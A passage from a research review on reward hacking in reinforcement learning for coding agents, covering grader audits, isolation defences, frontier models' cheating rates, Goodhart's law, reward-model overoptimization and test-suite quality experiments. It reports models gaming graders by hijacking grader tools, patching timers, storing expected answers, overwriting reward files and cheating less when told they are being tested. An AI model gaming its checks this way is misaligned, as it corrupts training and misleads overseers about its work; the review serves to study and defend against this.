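The rise from 323 to 409 is harder to explain. The SETA count didn't change, so all 86 additional tasks come from the Terminal-Bench collections, where the count doubled. New attacks don't seem to be the reason, because the number of recorded exploits, the number of passing runs and the result of the hand check are all the same. A looser standard of confirmation doesn't fully explain the rise either, because Bercovich and colleagues had only 395 candidate tasks before a second round of attacks and checks cut them to 331. Zeng and colleagues give no reason for the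 change in their description of the audit. Until somebody explains it, neither 13 nor 47 is safe to quote alone for Terminal Bench 2.0.

The higher figure is plausible, though. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave newer and older models three attempts at each of 102 Terminal Bench tasks, again without the grader's code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the attackers in the original audits, got past the grader in 23.2% of its attempts and at least once on 37.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 got past it at least once on 87.3% of them. The tasks weren't a random sample, because the researchers needed ones that a weaker model could solve and that had legitimate solutions to replay. But the share of tasks found exploitable depends on which model attacks and how many attempts it gets, so all the audit figures are best read as minimums.

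The Terminal Bench 2.0 figures are also for an older set of tasks. Version 2.1 revised 28 of them after a community review, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes the newer version as having fewer unintended exploits.

### Isolating the grader

A task author can block many of these exploits without writing better tests, by running the grader in a separate container and copying over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. The agent's background processes and altered system tools then stay in the original container.

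Zeng and colleagues measured how much this helps before any other repair. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of deliberate attempts that earn full reward without solving the task. On KernelBench, they required a reported speedup of at least tenfold. In one condition the attacker knew only the task and its working environment, and in another it could also read the current grader's code.

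| Tasks | Attacker | Without the code: before → after isolation | With the code: before → after isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% | 82.4% → 89.9% |
| Terminal Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% | 99.3% → 96.1% |
| KernelBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% → 0% | 95.6% → 96.9% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 3.1% | 98.1% → 92.5% |
| SETA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0% → 46.9% | 80.6% → 86.5% |
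| SETA | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1% → 62.8% | 98.9% → 95.1% |

Isolation nearly eliminated attacks on KernelBench by models that did not have the code. There, it included moving the timer, a frequent target, out of the submitted program's reach. Isolation also worked well against publicly known exploits on Terminal Bench, nearly all of which hijack the tools that the grader runs. When Opus 5 was given descriptions of those exploits, isolation cut its attack success rate from 95.4% to 18.3%. Legitimate solutions passed about as often as before.

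SETA benefited least. A likely reason is that many of its tasks, like the one with the virtual display, require the agent to change the machine itself. The grader has to receive some of those changes to judge them, and any of them may be fake.

Attackers who could read the grader's code did about as well after isolation as before. Zhong and colleagues argue that a policy in training normally can't read the code, so the results for attackers without it are closer to real conditions. That seems right at the start of a training run. But the results with the code show that many exploitable flaws remain after isolation, and a policy can learn about a grader from its rewards without seeing its code. The Gaia2 policy learned what the judge model would accept this way. Removing these flaws takes better checks, and repeated rounds of attack and repair are one way to develop those checks.

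### Are newer models less inclined to cheat?

The attackers in the audits were told to cheat, so the audits measure what is possible, not what a model would do by itself. Models also cheat without being told to. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute defined cheating as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules, for instance by searching the web for an existing answer. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese-language account, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026).

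More recent results look better. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), published in TechRadar, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The article's description of the report fits the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

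Low cheating rates are evidently achievable, but not every current model has one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. A Ukrainian article, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan's own page lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%.

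Gray Swan's rates and the British ones come from different tasks and use different definitions of cheating, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Comparisons between successive models on the same test are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two Anthropic models in an environment built to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%, which is a real improvement if the result holds up.

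In the same experiment, Fable 5.2's rate dropped to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, to 53%. So some of the low rates on public benchmarks may come from models recognising that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed grader in a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task by doing an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. These results come from a couple of days' work, and the post calls them very tentative.

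Lower cheating rates should still make training easier. If a policy rarely produces an exploit before training, the grader has fewer chances to reward it. Better graders may also be part of the reason for the lower rates. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists grading during reinforcement learning among the areas where it made alignment improvements. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, although those flags cover more than cheating.

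A weak grader is still unsafe even if a model has a low propensity to cheat. At a rate of 0.8%, 10,000 runs would contain about 80 attempts to cheat. Ordinary training tasks may prompt less cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios do, so the actual number could be much smaller, but training can reinforce even a single attempt that earns reward.

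## Why does optimization weaken the link between a score and robustness?

A static score measures how closely passing the tests correlates with being correct in a pool of programs. Training rewards only passing, so it can shift the policy towards programs that pass for some other reason, and the score is no guide to those. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 wording, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

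### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, each involving a goal (what somebody wants) and a metric (what they can measure). For a grader built on a test suite, the goal is a correct program and the metric is the test result.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, picking the highest score also favors errors that raise the score. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs for a hard task, none of them fully correct, and a script keeps the one that passes the most tests. That program is probably better than most, but it probably also has bugs that the tests miss, so its pass rate overstates its quality. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, error accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over the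 mean score. Every inexact metric has this problem, but it is mild because stronger selection still produces better programs on average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship. Each list in the three sorting tests has at most three numbers. This hardly matters for programs that people write, because a program that sorts short lists nearly always sorts long ones too. But a program with only three compare-and-swap steps can sort three numbers, so it passes every test even though it fails on longer lists. If the grader also rewards speed, training may well favour this program. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because they involve a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up.

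Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a metric in a way that bypasses the goal. Careful authors tend to write tests that run most of the code and also check the results, so high coverage and good bug detection often go together. But a manager who demands higher coverage can get it from tests that run the code without checking the results. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades. Similarly, a task author who deletes a valid test because the policy keeps failing it raises the pass rate without improving any program.

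Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. A reward for passing tests likewise favours anything that passes, including storing the expected answers and overwriting the reward file. An agent can also cause any of the other three effects, so the categories overlap.

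A static score can capture regressional Goodhart effects, since they already appear in ordinary programs. Extremal, causal and adversarial effects mostly appear after optimization starts, so a score computed on a fixed pool of programs measures little of them.

The size of the metric's errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model of a metric as goal plus error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is very weak. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. A grader that rewards speed could easily have errors of this kind. Ordinary timing noise might change a measured speedup by a few percent, but the KernelBench exploit that slowed down the reference program produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Measured and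 real speed could agree almost perfectly on a thousand ordinary kernels, and a kernel using such an exploit would still get the top score. A pass/fail grader limits how much reward a single wrong answer can get, but not how common that answer becomes.

### A strict definition of a hackable proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimizing a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the true reward, could make a policy worse. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

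$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but is really a loss.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because a higher proxy reward then never means fewer clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

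If policies can also act at random, almost no proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-constant proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. For example, suppose a pass/fail grader accepts one incorrect program. A policy that always submits that program has a reward of 1 and a correctness of 0, while a policy that writes a correct program half the time and a rejected one otherwise has a reward and a correctness of 0.5. The grader ranks the first policy higher, so a single accepted error is enough to make it hackable, even if its test suite has a perfect static score.

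The definition is more useful as a warning than as a measure, because it puts a nearly perfect grader in the same class as a terrible one. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it conservative because it considers any two policies, including ones that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive" and proposes an alternative that starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. Under this definition, a grader's safety depends on where training starts and how far it goes.

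### Rewards that rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much optimization is too much for learned reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

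Their measure of optimization was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the optimized policy and the initial one. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and

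$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the data. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Past the peak, the proxy's score keeps going up while the gold score falls.

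Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy lost less gold score when it was optimized too far. A KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

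Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of the curves mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart alone would let the gold score keep rising. They expected no adversarial effects because their GPT-3-generation models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could use them. Current agents can patch timers and read answer keys, so extrapolating these curves to them would be unwise.

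More recent work has looked at how the limit depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing the best of many answers using a limited number of noisy comparisons. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence that the policy may use, $\sigma$ the spread of the true rewards, and $p$ the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a prompt. They prove that the true gain is at most

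$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this ceiling and may exploit the proxy's mistakes. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Collecting more comparisons is an inefficient way to make optimization safer, because the limit on $K$ grows only with the logarithm of their number. Doubling the comparisons raises the limit by about 0.7. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is roughly $\log n - 1$, so twice the data supports choosing among about twice as many answers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ does. These numbers don't carry over to test suites, which aren't made of comparisons, but the safe amount of optimization against a test-based grader probably also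 depends on the evidence behind it.

### More accurate judges that train worse policies

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss, a static score of how well a model predicts held-out comparisons, would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data. Their results weakly supported this. If the hypothesis held for graders in general, a good static score would be enough to rank them by robustness.

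The link between a score and robustness doesn't seem to hold across different kinds of judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to pick the better of two stories, then used them to train story-writing policies. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered at once. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once produced policies with higher peak quality, as rated by the gold judge.

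At 4 billion parameters, training raised the reasoning judge's static accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at an Elo rating (based on wins in pairwise comparisons) of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy that learned from the untrained reasoning judge had a lower peak but stood at 542 at the same step, so the more accurate judge produced the worse policy after enough optimization. The policy that learned from the judge that answered immediately peaked at 961.

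Raychev and colleagues caution that the ranking of the two kinds of judge may not generalize. The two kinds also differed in how they were trained, the gold judge is itself a model, and a small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Static accuracy still had some value, because trained judges led to higher peaks than untrained ones.

Part of the explanation is probably that benchmarks test reward models on different answers from the ones they score in training. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts during policy training, so its accuracy on a benchmark's answers to other prompts can be misleading. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on a general benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicted which reward model would train the better policy much less well than accuracy on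 examples from the training set did. RewardBench 2 accuracy also correlated negatively with the trained policy's performance.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), written by the benchmark's creators, takes a more favourable but compatible view. It finds that the benchmark's scores are a good guide to best-of-$n$ sampling, but calls a high score necessary and not sufficient for reinforcement learning. The difference makes sense in terms of optimization pressure, because best-of-$n$ only chooses among answers that the initial policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can move to answers that it would almost never have written. The negative correlation suggests that in some settings a high score may not even be necessary.

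### An illustration with two prompts

A grader can accept many more errors during training even if the policy produces no new kinds of errors. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the policy is correct 50% of the time on prompt A and 0.1% of the time on prompt B. On each prompt, it also produces a wrong answer that the grader accepts 1% of the time. The grader accepts all the correct answers and rejects all the other wrong ones.

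If both prompts are equally common, 25.05% of all answers are correct and 1% are accepted errors. Precision is therefore 25.05/26.05, or 96%, which most task authors would be happy with.

Now suppose training moves all probability onto accepted answers and keeps their original proportions on each prompt. On prompt A, 50/51, or 98%, of answers are then correct. On prompt B, 1/1.1, or 91%, are accepted errors. The table also includes milder training, which multiplies the probability of every accepted answer relative to every rejected one by 20.

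| | Correct | Accepted errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 1% | 96% |
| Accepted answers favoured 20 to 1 | 48% | 9% | 84% |
| Only accepted answers left | 54% | 46% | 54% |

Wrong answers that the grader accepts rise from 1% to 46% of all answers, nearly all of them on prompt B, while correct answers rise from 25% to 54%. The grader accepts exactly the same answers as before, but its false-positive rate on the policy's answers rises from 1.3% to 100% because the only wrong answers the policy still gives are ones that pass.

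Most of the gain in correctness comes early in training, before most of the errors. After the milder training, the policy has little room to improve on prompt A, so nearly everything it can still gain is on prompt B, where a passing answer is usually wrong. This is one reason stopping early can help.

A check before training could easily miss the problem. Prompt B supplies only about 2% of the accepted answers, so someone who reads 100 of them will see about two from prompt B. Measuring precision on prompt B alone would give a much clearer warning, because it is only 9%. He and colleagues measured similarly low precision, 8%, for a weak model's programs on hard contest problems. In real training on leaky test suites, the proportions won't stay fixed, so the outcome may be better or worse than in this illustration.

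In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that almost all published error rates for graders come from fixed sets of outputs. They cite one model-based grader whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers got stronger. They point out that nobody has directly measured in reinforcement learning how far fixed-set audits understate the errors a policy can exploit.

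The survey's main conclusion is that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. Suppose that a grader accepts wrong answers at random with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at random with probability $\rho^-$. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds the average for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

When errors are random and $J$ is positive, correct answers still get more reward on average than wrong ones, and no kind of wrong answer gets more than another. Random errors therefore mostly slow learning down. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Some other models collapsed with less noise.

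Systematic errors depend on a feature of the answer that a policy can learn to produce. When researchers made a grader accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Two graders with the same false-positive rate can therefore have very different effects. The effect depends largely on the exposure of a grader's flaws, which is how often the policy already produces the flawed answers multiplied by how often the grader passes them. The errors in the two-prompt illustration are systematic because the same wrong answers pass every time.

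### When reward rises and correctness falls

Correctness still rose in the illustration because removing rejected answers without changing the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors can only make correct answers more common. For correctness to fall, training has to change that ratio on at least some prompts.

Moya and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming that the grader stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer. They also assume gradient flow, an idealized form of training that takes infinitely small steps in the direction that raises average reward fastest, with no sampling noise.

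Let $p$ be the share of answers that the grader accepts, which is also the average reward, and let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, or one minus precision. The probability of a correct answer is $p_G = p(1-q)$. With a dot for the rate of change,

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

The term $(1-q)\dot p$ is the correctness gained as the grader accepts more answers, and $p\dot q$ is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted answers is wrong. Correctness falls whenever the loss is larger than the gain. For example, suppose the grader accepts half of all answers ($p = 0.50$) and 20% of those are wrong ($q = 0.20$), so that 40% of answers are correct. If $p$ rises to 0.51 and $q$ to 0.22, the average reward rises, but the share of correct answers falls to 39.8%.

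Moya and colleagues then ask what makes accepted errors grow relative to correct answers. Divide the answers into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, let $v$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the change to the model's weights that most quickly makes the group more common in proportional terms. The log odds $z = \log(p_H/p_G)$ change at the rate

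$$\dot z = p(1-p)\,(L + B), \qquad L = (v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N), \qquad B = q\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2.$$

The self-reinforcing term, $B$, is called hack bias and is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows.

The leakage term $L$ depends on what the groups have in common. Suppose correct sorting programs handle the examples in the prompt more reliably than rejected programs do, and lookup programs handle them more reliably still. An update that teaches the policy to get the examples right then favours correct programs over rejected ones but favours lookup programs even more, so leakage is positive. If the features that distinguish correct programs from rejected ones also distinguish correct programs from lookup programs, leakage is negative and can outweigh hack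 bias.

In the simplest case, with one prompt, one answer of each kind, and a separate adjustable weight for each answer, the formula reduces to $\dot z = (1-p)(p_H - p_G)$. Whichever accepted answer is already more common becomes more common relative to the other. If prompts A and B each followed this rule, training would make the answers to A more than 98% correct and the answers to B more than 91% wrong.

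Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a small simulated policy, starting with an acceptance rate of two thirds. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Initial precision was therefore quite informative about how correctness would change. But in another experiment, they kept the initial share of errors at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers. Depending on those features, correctness declined early, declined late or kept rising. Two training runs can therefore start with the same grader precision and acceptance rate but have opposite results.

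They also checked whether the pattern holds outside gradient flow by training a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with GRPO. The model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code from a table in the prompt and write out the resulting 12 digits. The grader checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so copying it produced a wrong answer that the grader accepted.

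Over 20 rounds of training, acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs followed this pattern. Before this training began, the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint, and 56% of its accepted answers were already wrong. The experiment therefore shows that such a collapse can happen quickly, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

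### What the training record cannot reveal

Reward can rise whether training is succeeding or collapsing. Moya and colleagues prove that the training logs alone aren't always enough to tell which is happening, even if they contain every prompt, answer, reward and weight update.

The proof compares two possible definitions of correctness, one under which everything the grader accepts is correct and one under which some of it is wrong. The grader gives the same rewards in both cases, so training produces the same answers, updates and logs. A monitor that uses only the logs must therefore react the same way in both cases, so if it raises an alarm when there are errors, it also raises a false alarm when there are none.

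Even if we know that some accepted answers are wrong, we can't identify them from the logs alone. For any division of the accepted answers into correct and wrong, the logs would be the same if the two labels were swapped, so any rule for telling which answers are wrong fails under one of the two labellings. No automatic correction based only on the logs can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers, because the errors it removes under one labelling are correct answers under the other.

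A KL penalty has this limitation too. If the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy is $K$, the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. At $K = 0.02$ that is 10 percentage points, which could be reassuring if the reference rarely makes such errors. At $K = 2$ it is 100 points, so the bound rules nothing out. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't control whether it moves towards correct answers or errors.

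These results rule out only a guarantee that covers every definition of correctness consistent with the grader. People usually know much more about a task than the grader's rewards can tell them. Anyone who knows what sorting means can read the lookup program and see that it is wrong, and a monitor with the same knowledge could catch it too. But that knowledge has to come from outside the grader's rewards, and collecting more rewards from the same grader can't replace it.

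### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit is one source of outside knowledge because it shows whether a particular accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which change to the weights would make accepted errors more common, then change the weights in the opposite direction. Alone, this correction could also suppress correct answers, because they depend on the same weights as the errors. The researchers therefore remove the part of the correction that would affect overall acceptance. To a first approximation, any probability the accepted errors lose then goes to correct answers.

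With this correction, the digit-replacement model finished at 97.2% correct instead of 2.2%. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2% and reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72. The adjustment for acceptance mattered less than the audits. A cruder version without it was slower at first but finished at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% when only a quarter of the accepted answers were audited.

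The audits in this experiment were always right because a program could compute the true answer. For a coding task, the auditor might be a person or a more thorough set of hidden tests, and either could make mistakes. If the auditor accepts the same wrong answers as the grader, the correction does nothing to discourage them. Audits also have to continue as the policy changes, because a correction that works at one stage of training can weaken or even reverse later.

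## Do better test suites produce better-trained models?

Better test suites sometimes produce better models, but the gains have been small. Only a few experiments train the same model on the same tasks with test suites of different quality, and in the most careful one the models ended up about equally capable. Other experiments found that a single flaw in a grader can ruin a model. The harm seems to depend less on how many wrong answers a grader accepts than on whether one kind of wrong answer earns reward on many tasks.

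### Contest problems with stronger and weaker tests

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 5,000 contest problems. One run used their own HardTests suites as the grader, and the other used suites from TACO, an older collection. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. They then tested the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps of each run on 105 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

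| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed, and pass@10 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in ten attempts.

The model trained with the stronger suite scored 2.47 points higher in pass@1, a difference of about two and a half problems out of 105. Each suite had only one training run, so a different random seed might have closed or reversed the gap. The pass@10 gap of eight problems is more suggestive, but it also rests on one run per suite.

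Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how noisy these scores are. He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on about 5,000 of its own solutions, one per problem. Pass@1 was 36.00% when all the solutions had passed the tests, 34.00% when all had failed, and 32.75% when they picked solutions at random. A random mix of good and bad solutions shouldn't be worse than bad ones alone, so differences of a point or so probably mean little here.

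Even if the gap between the suites is real, incorrect programs passing the tests may not be the cause. TACO's tests also reject many correct programs. On average, they accepted 75% of GPT-4o's correct programs, while HardTests accepted 96%.

A larger comparison did not reproduce the advantage. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 contest problems with tests from five methods, using roughly 40 tests per problem each time. Training with their reimplementation of HardTests gave a LiveCodeBench score of 65.25, slightly below the 65.75 from tests written directly by a language model. Two other methods gave 65.41 and 66.21. The cap on the number of tests may have weakened HardTests, but its large lead in precision over directly written tests did not produce a higher score after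 training.

Their own method, RobustTests, scored higher, at 67.84. It collects programs that pass some of a problem's original tests and fail others, writes new tests to break them, and keeps a set that breaks them in varied ways. Giving a small reward for partly correct programs raised the score to 68.39. Each method has only a single score, so the lead of about two points over the others is promising but not conclusive.

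RobustTests also includes a program that filters out invalid test inputs. Without this filter, the score fell from 67.84 to 66.02, which removed most of its lead over the other methods. Tests that wrongly reject correct programs may therefore do about as much harm as missing tests.

### Real training tasks that accept wrong patches

Contest problems are unusually easy to test, but *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined bug fixes in real projects. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Rajan ran each patch against the task's own tests. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 tasks, or about 28.5%. On nine of those tasks, a patch from the first round passed, and on the other five, one passed after Claude had seen logs of its failures. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks built from Python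 projects, wrong patches passed on 4 of the 16 tasks with a clear result (25%), with only one patch per task.

Like the figures from the terminal-task audits, these rates are minimums for the sampled tasks, and they may not represent the benchmarks as a whole. The 49 sampled SWE-bench tasks all came from Astropy and Django, two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

Rajan then checked whether models score higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35. Across 134 public submissions, they scored 14.14 points higher on average, after an adjustment for difficulty as rated by human developers. The 95% interval of 11.80 to 16.48 points is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the submissions were independent, although all of them faced the same 49 tasks. If a few of the weak tasks are easier than the developers thought, every submission would tend to score higher on them. The gap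 is consistent with models getting credit for wrong patches, but it doesn't show that this happened.

Tests added to repair a weak suite can easily be wrong. Rajan had a language model write new tests for 11 tasks that had scored poorly in the audit. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed on the reference patch. One of them asserted that Django's `escape()` function turns HTML codes back into ordinary characters, when it does the opposite. Before Rajan ran the tests on the reference patches, a judge model read them and rated 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired. Discarding the tests that failed left only 3 repaired tasks, and having the language model try again raised the number to 9.

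None of this shows how the weak tests affect a model in training. The missing experiment, as Rajan pointed out, is to train on repaired and unrepaired versions of the same tasks with the same amount of compute.

### Three tests per exercise or a hundred

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran that kind of experiment on much simpler tasks. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained some models with the original tests as the grader and others with only the extra tests. Both groups used the same 250 exercises and five random seeds, and trained for 400 steps of GRPO. Zhang fixed the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data, and repeated the experiment with three small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

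For Qwen, the models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on 292 exercises that neither group had trained on. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a harmless difference. The scores came from MBPP+-style tests, which if anything should have favoured the group that trained on them.

Training reward, by contrast, was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, so anyone who used it to compare the two groups would have thought the weaker tests produced much better models.

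The small gap offers limited reassurance because neither group improved much. Both gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unseen MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, a similar set, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment rules out a large drop in ability, but the weak tests could still have substantially reduced the gain from training.

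Before training, Zhang also audited the original tests by sampling 16 programs per exercise from the model. An exercise's leakiness is the share of the programs passing its original tests that then fail the extra tests. If five of the 16 programs pass the original tests and two of those five fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 40%.

The audit predicted which exercises would give false reward. Across 216 exercises, the rank correlation between leakiness and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 exercises the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The rank correlations for DeepSeek and Llama were 0.81 and 0.70.

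Leakiness is a static score, so static scores can be informative about training. Unlike a benchmark's score, it uses wrong programs from the model that is about to train on the tests, so it reflects which mistakes that model tends to make as well as which ones the tests accept.

It was much less useful for predicting harm. On unseen exercises with leaky original tests, the Qwen models trained on the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher than the others, but the DeepSeek models trained on them scored 1.39 points lower.

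A program that fails an extra test isn't always wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests in the Qwen runs and confirmed that about 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests, which sometimes reject correct code or use inputs that the exercise doesn't allow. The confirmed share was 69% under an early version of the audit's rules, and it fell as Zhang identified more of these faults. The confirmed share was 45% for DeepSeek and 63% for Llama, though the Llama programs had the least thorough check.

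The experiment therefore compared a small suite that accepts some wrong programs with a large one that rejects some correct ones. A grader that rarely made either error might have produced a bigger difference.

### Did training teach the models to exploit the tests?

A model could receive false reward in two ways. Training could teach it to write more programs that pass the tests without being correct, which Zhang calls learned exploitation. Or the model could already be making those mistakes and the tests fail to catch them, which Zhang calls selection. Several findings support selection.

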